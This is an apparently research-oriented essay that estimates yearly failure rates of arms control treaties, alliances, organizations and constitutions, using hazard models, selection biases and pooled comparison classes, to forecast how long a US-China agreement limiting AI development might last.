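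A demanding agreement can still last if its members wouldn't gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues point out that world trade rules became stricter in the 1990s as enforcement grew stronger. The old trade system authorized sanctions only once, whereas the World Trade Organization authorizes retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously object. A government's beliefs can also remove the temptation to cheat. In Carlsmith's example, fear of extinction keeps each government from rushing to build superintelligence as long as the other holds back. An AI agreement between them would be demanding, because both would otherwise rush, but neither would gain by cheating. The historical rate for easy promises might then be a fair guide, provided both governments really hold those beliefs.

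### Failures that nobody would survive to record

If the collapse of an agreement had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be calculating failure rates today. The historical record therefore contains only failures that people survived. This is an *observer selection effect*, and it makes the past look safer than it was.

The size of the effect depends on how many failures would have been fatal to everyone. If agreements fail at rate h and a share q of failures kills all possible observers, the survivors will on average record failures at a rate of

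h × (1 − q)

If one in ten arms control breakdowns would have ended humanity, the recorded rate of 1.2% implies a true rate of about 1.4%. If half would have done so, the true rate is 2.4%.

All seven recorded breakdowns were survivable, but this is weaker evidence against the higher share of fatal breakdowns than it looks. If half of all breakdowns were fatal, the chance of seven survivable ones in a row would be 1 in 128. However, anyone able to do this calculation must be living in a world where every breakdown so far was survivable.

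The historical record would miss any failure that killed everyone, but this observer selection has little effect on a count of treaties, alliances and organizations. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 did not bring the world close to nuclear war. The naval treaties collapsed shortly before a world war, but neither that war nor the failure of any alliance before 1945 could have killed everyone, because no country had weapons capable of it. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave some survivors.

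Missing failures would matter much more in the record of an AI agreement itself. After 25 years without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 12% on the yearly failure rate, but only for failures that people could survive and record. The estimate would not limit the risk of a secret project that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

### The direction of each bias

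The table lists the main biases, including some from earlier parts of the record. Multiplying all the corrections together would exaggerate the total because some of them overlap. For example, demanding agreements fail more often, perhaps partly because their members have more to gain from hidden violations.

| Source of bias | Effect on the estimated yearly failure rate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
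| Agreements that failed before the list began | Too low | 0.9% instead of 3% in the example; probably small for organizations; eight missing cases would double the arms control rate |
| Organizations that exist only on paper | Too low | At least 1.7 times for economic organizations, and possibly much more |
| Undiscovered violations | Too low | About half the true rate after 20 years, if outsiders discover 10% of hidden violations a year |
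| Mostly easy promises | Too low for a demanding agreement | 1.2% for all arms control, compared with 2.2% for limits on existing weapons or tests |
| Failures that would have killed all observers | Too low | Probably small for past treaties |
| Replacements and mergers counted as failures | Too high | 1.1% instead of 0.6% for organizations |
| Quiet successes missing from lists of famous agreements | Too high | Unknown |
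| Unratified agreements that states observed anyway | Too high | Probably small |
| Proposals that never took effect | None, if kept separate | About 40% of proposed arms control agreements |

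## Whether agreements become safer or weaker with age

A single yearly failure rate implies that an agreement signed last month and one signed fifty years ago are equally likely to fail next year. If the failure rate rises or falls with age, which statisticians call *duration dependence*, forecasts for thirty years or a century could be badly wrong.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists several good reasons, taken from theories of international organizations, to expect old agreements to be safer. Governments adapt their laws and routines to an organization's rules, and would lose the benefit of that work if the organization ended. Staff gain expertise, and look for new tasks when the old ones run out. The first organization in a field can set standards that later competitors have to follow. An AI inspectorate might become entrenched in this way if chip makers built its monitoring equipment into their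 products.

But agreements can also weaken with age. The longer an alliance lasts, the more time there is for the changes in power, politics and threats that Leeds and Savun link to its ending. New technology can make an agreement's terms outdated too. Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a 2007 draft study. An AI agreement that defined dangerous systems by the computation used to train them could go out of date much faster, because better algorithms need less computation.

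### A formula for ageing

The usual way to put ageing into a model is the *Weibull* hazard:

h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1)

Here t is the agreement's age, s sets the timescale, and k is the shape parameter. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls with age, and if k is above 1, it rises. The chance of surviving to age t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The table compares three agreements that each have a 70% chance of lasting 30 years.

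| Shape (k) | Yearly rate at age 1 | Yearly rate at age 30 | Chance of lasting 5 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% | 86% | 70% | 52% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 94% | 70% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 98% | 70% | 11% |

A falling failure rate is bad for a five-year pause, because it puts most of the danger at the start, but very good for an agreement that has to last a century. A serious limitation of the Weibull formula is that its rate can only rise throughout or fall throughout, so it can't describe an agreement that is most likely to fail partway through its life.

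### Organizations and alliances

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the survival of international organizations drops fairly quickly during their first three decades, then more slowly, and stabilizes at about age 50. She cautions that the estimates for the oldest organizations are uncertain because few have reached 100, and that old organizations also differ from young ones in other ways, such as having started before a world war.

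A survival curve that flattens isn't proof that organizations grow safer. At a constant 1.1% a year, 28 out of 100 organizations would end in their first 30 years, 20 in the next 30 and 15 in the 30 after that, simply because fewer would be left each time. It is better to look at the yearly rate in each age group, using rough estimates of the exposure at each age:

| Age of organization | Endings | Approximate exposure in years | Yearly rate |
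|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 47 | 5,400 | 0.9% |
| 10 to 20 | 64 | 4,800 | 1.3% |
| Over 20 | 107 | 10,300 | 1.0% |

The last rate could be between 0.9% and 1.3%, depending on the average age of the organizations still operating. These figures are too coarse to show whether the rate falls after age 30 or 50, but they don't suggest that the first decade is especially dangerous.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also looked at the First World War and found that age made no difference. Of the 47 organizations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or within about a decade of it. Those 16 were 22 years old on average in 1914, compared with 23 for the survivors. She suggests that nearly all organizations may have been too young then for age to matter, or that older organizations usually last because they have more members in more regions rather than because of age itself.

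The main study of alliances reached the opposite conclusion. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, followed 207 alliances with a hazard model that accounted for changes in their circumstances. Alliances appeared more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, contrary to one theory he tested, that they become institutionalized and therefore harder to abandon. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* studied 63 long-running rivalries between states and found that the hazard rate for a rivalry ending also rose strongly with age.

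Alliances may dissolve more often as they age without being violated more often. In the alliances that Leeds and Savun studied, violations came after 8.8 years on average and renegotiations after 14.3. If both had constant rates, these averages would be about the same. Violation therefore seems to become less common, relative to renegotiation, as an alliance gets older. Leeds and Savun say that earlier studies tended to treat every ending as a violation, so part of the rise in dissolution that Bennett found may come from governments updating old treaties.

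### Constitutions, states and ceasefires

National constitutions resemble treaties in that no outside power reliably enforces them. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* considers whether they "wither" or "crystallize" with age, without predicting which effect would be stronger. It follows constitutions from 1789 onwards. About 7% failed before age two, half were gone by age 18, and 19% would reach 50. Those figures imply that the yearly failure rate falls only a little with age, from about 3.6% in the first two years and 3.8% on average up to age 18 to 3.0% from 18 to 50.

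The exact shape is less certain. The draft shows two peaks in the hazard rate, at about ages 10 and 35. The finished book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, has only one, according to an extract in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, a blog post by one of the book's authors. The rate peaks at 2.7% a year at age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. But according to the publisher's description, only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, which requires an average rate of 3.6% a year, well above that peak. The published curve has presumably been smoothed or adjusted, so its shape is probably more reliable than its level.

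Constitutions that were easy to amend lasted much longer. In the draft's model, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. If this carries over to treaties, being able to update technical limits could affect a treaty's survival more than its age does.

Studies of whole states have reached three different conclusions about how the risk of ending changes with age. Samuel Arbesman's analysis of 42 ancient empires found that they were as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, according to Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). A study of 22 Chinese dynasties found that their lifespans followed a power law, which implies that the risk falls with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk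 rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. It used Kemp's data on 324 premodern states, and a second database of 291 gave a similar result, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

The rise that Scheffer and colleagues found could have several causes, including environmental damage and growing inequality. One of them, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition.

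The way Kemp chose the states may also explain part of the rise. To qualify, a state needed institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not meet that test, and leaving out such kingdoms makes young states look safer than they were. Even if the ageing is real, it happens over two centuries, so it is weak evidence of whether a treaty is safer at 30 years than at 10.

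The pattern can also differ between countries. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in some countries the failure rate was high at first, then steady, then high again. More than 70% of these countries scored badly on an index of state fragility.

Ceasefires are closer to arms control because the parties are enemies. Some collapse within days or months, and others hold for years. Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) used hazard analysis to study how long peace lasts after a war, and found that stronger agreements last longer. The opposing view is that a ceasefire agreement merely reflects how likely the war was to resume anyway. If so, ten years of peace may show that conditions were good from the start, not that the peace has become stronger.

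### How a mixed group can seem to grow safer

Suppose a group of 100 agreements contains 50 fragile ones that fail at 10% a year and 50 sturdy ones that fail at 1%. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart, and each agreement's failure rate stays the same as it ages.

| Years since signing | Fragile agreements left | Sturdy agreements left | Yearly rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
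| 10 | 17 | 45 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 6 | 41 | 2.2% |
| 50 | fewer than 1 | 30 | 1.1% |

The group's failure rate falls by four-fifths, although no agreement has grown safer, because the fragile agreements fail first and those that remain are mostly sturdy. This is an effect of *unobserved heterogeneity*, meaning differences in fragility that the data don't measure. *Frailty or resilience?*, a study of skeletons from medieval London, explains that demographers use *frailty* to mean a person's risk of death relative to others in the population.

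This sorting can even hide the fact that agreements are getting weaker. If every agreement's own failure rate grew by 2% of its value each year, the fragile ones would fail at 14.9% a year by year 20 and the sturdy ones at 1.5%. The group's rate would still fall, from 5.5% to 2.7%.

Zorn's *Modeling Duration Dependence* (2000) calls duration dependence "spurious" when it comes from sorting and "true" when age itself changes the risk. If age itself makes agreements safer, a government that puts extra effort into protecting one during its first few years also makes it safer later. If the failure rate falls only because of sorting, surviving those years suggests that an agreement is sturdy, but a fragile one that reaches year 20 still has a 10% chance of failing in the next year.

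Adding more variables to a model can help separate the two explanations, but the result then depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Bennett (1999), in *Parametric models, duration dependence, and time-varying data revisited*, warns that an effect of age can appear or disappear when researchers add or remove variables that change over time. For example, alliances might fail more often with age only because shifts in power accumulate. A model that included those shifts might show no effect of age.

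*Time is Not A Theoretical Variable* (Beck 2010) questions whether researchers can draw any substantive conclusion from an effect of age. *Reply to "Time is Not A Theoretical Variable"* (Carter and Signorino 2010) answers that a graph of the hazard rate can still be informative. Both positions seem reasonable. A forecaster can use a pattern without knowing its cause, provided the new agreement comes from the same kind of mixture of agreements as the old ones.

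### When fragility varies smoothly

Real agreements don't come in just two types. A more realistic model gives each agreement its own constant rate λ and lets the rates vary across the group according to a gamma distribution, with a density proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

The average rate at the start is α/β. Only a share e^(−λt) of the agreements with rate λ survive t years, and multiplying the density by that share turns β into β + t. The group's rate at age t is therefore

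h(t) = α / (β + t)

and the chance that an agreement from the group lasts t years is (β/(β + t))^α.

The formula is the same as the Bayesian estimate for an agreement with no failures, (a + d)/(b + T) with d = 0, but this version describes real differences between many agreements rather than uncertainty about one agreement's rate. In both versions, each year without a failure is evidence that the agreement is one of those less likely to fail.

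With α = 0.71 and β = 13, the gamma model's rate starts at 5.5%, falls to 2.2% at year 20 and reaches 1.1% at year 50, the same figures as in the two-group example. By year 500 it has fallen to 0.14%, while the two-group rate never goes below 1%. Fifty years of data could fit both models equally well without showing which is right about the distant future.

### Sorting among arms control agreements

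The twenty arms control agreements between rivals appear to get safer with age. They broke down at 1.7% a year before age 20 and at 0.7% afterwards. Separating them by what members gave up removes the difference:

| Agreements | Before age 20 | After age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 5 breakdowns in 301 years (1.7%) | 2 in 274 years (0.7%) |
| Limits on existing weapons or tests | 4 in 183 years (2.2%) | 2 in 89 years (2.2%) |
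| Bans on unused options | 0 in 100 years | 0 in 185 years |

Agreements that limited existing weapons or tests were just as likely to break down after age 20 as before. The overall breakdown rate fell after age 20 because two-thirds of the agreement-years past that age come from the five bans on unused options, such as the Seabed Treaty. Only six of the agreements limiting existing weapons or tests broke down, so a real effect of age could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, these numbers are no reason to expect such agreements to become safer after age 20.

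### Age, founding date and historical period

An agreement's age is the current year minus the year it began, so it is hard to tell whether an agreement failed because of its age, because of when it began, or because of what was happening when it failed.

Organizations can seem to grow safer or weaker with age even when age has no effect. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the calendar year, and is 3% a year from 1930 to 1950 and 1% afterwards. Organizations that began in 1930 would seem to grow safer at age 20, because their hazard rate would drop in 1950. If the rate rose again in 2020, organizations that began in 1980 would seem to weaken at age 40.

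More data of the same kind won't fully solve the problem. Suppose a model multiplies the hazard rate by

exp(A × age + P × current year + F × founding year)

An agreement's age is always the current year minus its founding year, so a researcher can't tell from the data alone how much of a steady trend belongs to each of the three. Adding any number to the coefficients on age and founding year, and subtracting it from the coefficient on current year, leaves every prediction unchanged. Separating the three requires an assumption, for example that the founding year has no effect of its own.

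That assumption would be doubtful for constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* reports an average lifespan of 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years since, and the trend remains after adjusting for other differences. Constitutions written from 1919 to 1944 were more fragile than earlier ones, and those written since 1945 are more fragile still. Most constitutions that have reached 100 come from the earlier era, so age may look more protective than it is.

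Arms control has the same problem. Four treaties broke down after 2000, as relations between Russia and the West worsened, and the period explains these breakdowns at least as well as age does. The ABM Treaty was 30 years old and the INF Treaty 31, which might suggest a higher risk at about that age, but the CFE Treaty was 15 and Open Skies 18. Comparing agreements of different ages during the same crisis avoids some of this difficulty, and the one such comparison here, of organizations in the First World War, found no effect of age.

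### Whether an agreement could last for ever

An agreement can survive indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls fast enough for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* applies this condition to AI.

Consider a rate of 1/20 in the first year, 1/21 in the second, 1/22 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving n years is

19/20 × 20/21 × 21/22 × … = 19/(19 + n)

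because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The result keeps shrinking towards zero as n grows, so the agreement will eventually fail. The gamma model leads to the same conclusion, since its rate also falls roughly as 1/t. So does the Weibull formula for any shape.

If the rate instead starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The chance of never failing is then about e^(−0.5), or 60%.

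| How the rate changes | Rate in year 31 | Chance of lasting 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 5% | 21% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 1/20, 1/21, 1/22 … | 2% | 39% | 16% | 2% |
| Shrinks by a tenth each year | 0.2% | 62% | 60% | 60% |

Any fall in the yearly failure rate helps a lot if an agreement has to last only 30 years, and it hardly matters whether the yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future years. But a permanent ban has a chance of lasting forever only if that total is finite.

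No failure rate in the records fell by a tenth each year. The yearly failure rate for constitutions fell from 2.7% at age 15 to about 2% at age 50, a relative decline of less than 1% a year. If it kept falling at that pace forever, the yearly risks from age 15 onward would add up to about 3.2, and a constitution that had reached 15 would have a 4% chance of lasting indefinitely.

Some dangers probably don't shrink as an agreement ages. Suppose an agreement's internal risks start at 5% a year and shrink by a tenth each year, but a great-power war that would end it has a constant 0.5% yearly chance. The agreement's chance of lasting 100 years is about 36%, compared with 60% without the risk of war, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. To make indefinite survival possible, governments would have to keep reducing the risk of war as well as strengthening the agreement.

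### Predicting the future from present age

The *Lindy* rule holds that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a precise version in 1993. If someone observes a thing at a random moment in its existence, the share of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For a thing of age t, the chance of lasting at least f more years is therefore

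t / (t + f)

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His argument gives a 50% chance that the wall had between 2⅔ and 24 years left, and it fell 20 years later. For a 25-year-old treaty, the 95% range for its remaining life runs from about eight months to 975 years, which is too wide to help a government plan.

This is the same formula that Sevilla and Erdil recommend for events that haven't happened yet, and it implies a hazard rate of 1/t.

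The Lindy pattern can arise simply because fragile agreements fail first, leaving the durable ones. In the gamma model with α = 0.71 and β = 13, no individual agreement becomes safer with age, yet an agreement has even odds of lasting another 22 years when it is new, another 55 at age 20 and another 104 at age 50. But if even the most durable agreements fail at 1% a year, as in the two-group example, the median remaining life stops growing at about 69 years, and the Lindy rule would be far too optimistic about very old agreements.

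The rule is too pessimistic for young agreements, partly because Gott's argument assumes that an agreement is observed at a random moment in its lifetime, which is not the case when it is assessed in the weeks after signing.

The arms control record gives a fairer test if we use only the years after each agreement's tenth. If the breakdown rate at age t had been 1/t, we would expect about 17 breakdowns after year ten among the fifteen agreements that lasted longer than that. There were five, or seven if the expiries of START I and New START count.

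## Choosing comparison cases and calculating a rate for an AI agreement

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be a form of arms control, a deal between two nuclear powers, a limit on a profitable industry and, if it had its own inspectors, an international organization. Past agreements of these kinds failed at very different rates, so a forecaster's estimate can vary widely depending on which kind they use for comparison.

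Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it arise for every informative definition of probability, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. He suggests treating every probability as conditional, so that a forecaster would state the chance of failure given that an agreement is, say, a two-country arms treaty. He concedes that this doesn't settle which condition to use.

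A narrower class of comparison cases usually fits better but contains fewer cases. The twenty arms control agreements between rivals broke down at a rate of 1.2% a year, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.5%. Keeping only those that limited existing weapons or tests raises the rate to 2.2% and widens the interval to 0.8% to 4.8%. Also excluding agreements with more than two members gives a similar rate, 2.1%, but widens the interval to 0.4% to 6.1%. Earlier agreements between the United States and China to limit AI would fit best, but there are none.

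The voluntary AI accords that governments and companies signed in 2026 are too recent to help estimate a failure rate. None is a year old, and by the rule of three, even a full year without a failure would rule out only rates above three failures a year.

### What would have to last

Two proposals show what an AI agreement might contain. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which companies could keep building powerful models unless auditors found the danger unacceptable.

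| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Essential members | United States and China, each with a veto | United States and China |
| Limits | No training run above 10^24 computing operations; restrictions on research into better algorithms | Oversight above a threshold that government AI safety institutes set; a pause if they find unacceptable risk |
| Verification | Inspected sites for every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025); intelligence gathering, interviews, whistleblowers | Audits of models and companies, tracking of chip sales, inspections |
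| Exit | 12 months' notice | Not specified |
| Length | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Not specified |

The exit clause in the draft is much harsher than the one in an ordinary arms treaty. During the 12-month withdrawal period, the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other members are still allowed to sabotage or bomb its AI facilities later if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. This would probably make lawful withdrawal rare, but a government that wanted to leave might keep its chips and cheat instead. A rate for this agreement should therefore come from records of violations as well as withdrawals.

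Finke recommends an agreement that is much easier to leave. It would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

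That design puts much of the risk on a single date. A 10% chance that the members fail to renew in year five is equivalent to 2.1% a year over those five years, but the agreement would show no sign of failure before the deadline.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty could fail without any state withdrawing or clearly breaking it, for example if a safety institute approved a dangerous model under political pressure. Historical rates of withdrawal and violation do not include this kind of failure.

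### Which past agreements are similar

The table compares an AI agreement with the main groups of past agreements on five features that probably affect how often agreements fail or how much a failure matters.

| Group | Rivalry between members | States that could end it alone | Benefit given up | Ease of detecting a breach | Cost of one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organizations | Usually low | Often none | Usually small | Varies | Usually small |
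| Two-country alliances | Low | Two | Small until a war starts | High in wartime | Possibly a lost war |
| Limits on existing weapons or tests | High | Two to five | Large | Fairly high | Serious, but usually reparable |
| Bans on unused options | High | Few or none | Small | High on the seabed, low for germ weapons | Usually limited |
| AI agreement | High | At least two | Very large | High for big data centres, low for research | Possibly irreversible |

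Limits on existing weapons or tests are the closest match, because rivals gave up something they were using. The match is still imperfect because the chips and research that an AI agreement restricts could also make a country much richer, whereas a battleship has no commercial value.

Alliances are a worse match for an AI agreement on rivalry between members, but a good one on the number of states whose exit could end the agreement, since either partner can end a two-country alliance. Organizations are the worst match because most can lose a member without much harm, and the data record whether they exist, not whether governments obey their rules.

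Detection depends heavily on when the breach happens. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a forbidden training run but a poor chance of finding every copy of the finished model.

The estimate also depends on how much harm a breach does. A cruiser that was 20% over the treaty limit did little harm by itself, so counting it as a failure would overstate the danger. One hidden AI project could defeat the purpose of an agreement. A forecaster therefore can't dismiss rare or secret violations of an AI agreement as minor, though the greater harm doesn't necessarily make failure more frequent.

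### Combining the groups

One could use only the closest group, which has six failures, or add all the groups together, which would give 229. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. It uses evidence from every group but gives more influence to groups that are similar or have long records. A simple version multiplies each group's failures and years by a similarity weight between 0 and 1:

pooled rate = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …) / (s₁T₁ + s₂T₂ + …)

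Here d is a group's number of failures, T is its exposure and s is its weight. Giving alliances a weight of 0.1 means ten years of alliance history count as much as one year of the closest group's history.

| Group | Failures | Years | Yearly rate | Weight | Weighted failures | Weighted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on existing weapons or tests | 6 | 272 | 2.2% | 1 | 6.0 | 272 |
| Bans on unused options, counting the Soviet germ programme | 1 | 234 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 117 |
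| Two-country alliances, violations | 105 | 3,878 | 2.7% | 0.1 | 10.5 | 388 |
| Organizations that ended without a successor | 117 | about 20,400 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 1.2 | 204 |
| Total | | | | | 18.2 | 981 |

The pooled rate is 18.2/981, or 1.9% a year. Giving every group full weight would lower it to 0.9%, because organizations supply more than four-fifths of all the years and would dominate the result.

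The weights are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones. Raising the weight for organizations from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the rate to 1.3%. Raising the weight for alliances from 0.1 to 0.3 increases it to 2.2%. Statisticians can estimate such weights from how much the groups differ, but four groups are too few for that to work well.

If the 18.2 weighted failures were ordinary independent events, the 95% interval would be about 1.1% to 2.9%. That interval is much too narrow for an AI agreement, because it assumes the agreement's true rate equals the weighted average of the groups. A single group's rate can be far from that average. European limits on whole arsenals failed at 5.8% a year, and the naval treaties between the world wars broke down at 12% a year. Both groups overlap with the closest group in the table, so adding them to the pool would count some failures twice.

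### Averaging over uncertain rates

A forecaster can represent this wider uncertainty by assuming, for example, that the true yearly rate is equally likely to be 0.5%, 2% or 8%. The lowest rate is close to those for organizations and for bans on unused options, and the middle one is close to the pooled estimate. The highest is between the rates for European arsenal limits and for the interwar naval treaties.

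The table shows the chance that an agreement survives t years at each yearly failure rate λ, calculated as e^(−λt). The last two rows combine the rates in two ways.

| Yearly rate | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| 8% | 67% | 20% | 2% | under 1% |
| Average of the three survival chances | 85% | 59% | 39% | 25% |
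| Survival at the average rate, 3.5% | 84% | 50% | 17% | 3% |

The correct answer is in the fourth row. Averaging the rates before calculating survival makes little difference over five years, but it lowers the estimated chance of surviving 50 years from 39% to 17%.

For example, if there are 300 agreements, 100 at each rate, about 90, 67 and 20 of them are left after 20 years, a total of 177, or 59%. After 50 years about 78, 37 and 2 are left, or 39%. Because nearly all the agreements with the 8% rate have failed by then, the average rate among the survivors is only 1.1%. Using a fixed rate of 3.5% amounts to assuming that a third of the survivors still have the 8% rate.

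The same reasoning applies to a single agreement whose failure rate is unknown. If it survives 20 years, the best estimate of its yearly risk falls from 3.5% to 1.9%. Averaging the possible rates before calculating survival always gives a lower chance of survival than calculating it at each rate and averaging the results, because survival falls steeply as the rate rises from zero and then levels off.

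The estimate also depends on the credences. Someone who puts one-half on a yearly failure rate of 8%, one-third on 2% and one-sixth on 0.5% gets a 48% chance of the agreement lasting 20 years. Reversing those credences gives 71%. Over 50 years, the estimate depends mostly on the lowest rate, which accounts for two-thirds of the 39%. Someone who thinks a rate of 0.5% is impossible for an agreement between rivals should therefore be far more pessimistic about a fifty-year halt than this table suggests.

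### How more efficient training could raise the risk

The historical record may understate the failure rate of an AI agreement because better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given level of capability, by about two-thirds a year. Old treaties on battleships did not face a similar fall in the steel needed to build one.

Estimates of the speed vary a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found an improvement of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about six times a year, though direct comparisons between models trained with similar computing power gave a very wide range. The estimates Barnett collects run from three to 60 times.

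Even at the lower estimates, progress would soon undermine a fixed cap. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 10^24 operations would after five years achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. A stricter initial cap would only delay the problem. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. At the same rate of progress, a run at the strictest threshold would achieve what a run at the loosest does today in a little over eight years.

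Small clusters are a separate problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and such a cluster can do about 10^22 operations in a week, or 5 × 10^23 in a year. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. Suppose it would take 10^27 operations with today's methods, or 2,000 times what the small cluster can do in a year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the cluster becomes sufficient after

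t = ln(2,000) / ln(g)

years. That is 11 years if efficiency doubles each year, seven if it triples and about four if it improves sixfold. At 60 times a year it would take less than two.

These dates assume that progress continues during the agreement, which it might not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger gains when more computing power is used. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from using more computing power, and a cap on training would also slow the progress that threatens the cap.

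The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow efficiency gains further. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, the small cluster would need 42 years to become sufficient. Scher and colleagues think such restrictions are enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. But as Barnett points out, watching those people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

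Governments could also keep lowering the limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change them at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. Either country could therefore let the agreement become useless by refusing to accept lower limits. A historian might still record the agreement as in force, with no withdrawals or violations.

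If the two countries keep tightening the limits, inspectors will have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. The next table assumes that the yearly failure rate starts at 2% and doubles each time the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls a thousandfold. No data support that specific rate of increase, but some increase seems likely.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time for the failure rate to double | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
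|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2 times | 10 years | 89% | 75% | 42% |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 88% | 69% | 23% |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 85% | 57% | 2% |

Under these assumptions, the historical rate would still be a fair guide for a five-year pause. For a twenty-year halt, the speed of algorithmic progress matters more than whether the starting rate is 1% or 3%.

### Reasons an AI agreement might be sturdier

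There are also reasons to think the historical rate is too high. Leaders would presumably make an agreement only if they saw superintelligence as a threat to their own countries. Finke argues that a comparable fear of nuclear war persuaded governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too costly or intrusive. Barnett adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be worried enough to punish cheating elsewhere.

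But greater danger can also make an agreement harder to sustain. Gan models an agreement in which each country deters cheating by threatening to restart its own AI programme. If a race would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than join one, even after catching its rival cheating, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breach. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible. At the model's standard monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

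When the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is only 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but each country gains less from cooperation and is unwilling to pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation then ends almost immediately. Within this model, the stakes can therefore be too high or too low for a stable agreement.

The argument from verification is simpler. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors also don't need to catch every cheat. In the main version of Gan's model, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough at the start to make cheating unprofitable for a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so an agreement meant to prevent even one success would need much better inspections.

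Cooperation in the model lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if the agreement also commits both countries to the same amount of safety research and inspectors can confirm it. The balance of computing power between the countries has a larger effect. In the main version, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. A follower just as far behind in capability but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and cooperation could not begin at the standard monitoring cost.

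Gan says these dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. One can still use the model by treating its mechanism as a separate way an AI agreement could end. If something like it had a one-in-four chance of ending the agreement within five years, the agreement's chance of lasting that long would fall from 85%, the figure from the three historical rates, to 64%.

A forecaster who is persuaded by the arguments for sturdiness could instead halve all three rates, which raises the chance of lasting 20 years from 59% to 74%. One who is more impressed by algorithmic progress could double them, which lowers the chance to 44%. We can't tell from the historical record which adjustment is right, because no past agreement had the same combination of high stakes and rapidly falling costs of cheating.

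### Failure followed by repair

So far the calculation has treated the first failure as the end, but governments sometimes restore an agreement or replace it. Suppose a working agreement fails at 5% a year, and a failed one returns at 20% a year. Over a long period, failures and restorations have to balance. If A is the share of time during which restraint holds,

A × 5% = (1 − A) × 20%

so A is 20/25, or 80%. On average, restraint holds for 20 years, lapses for five and then returns.

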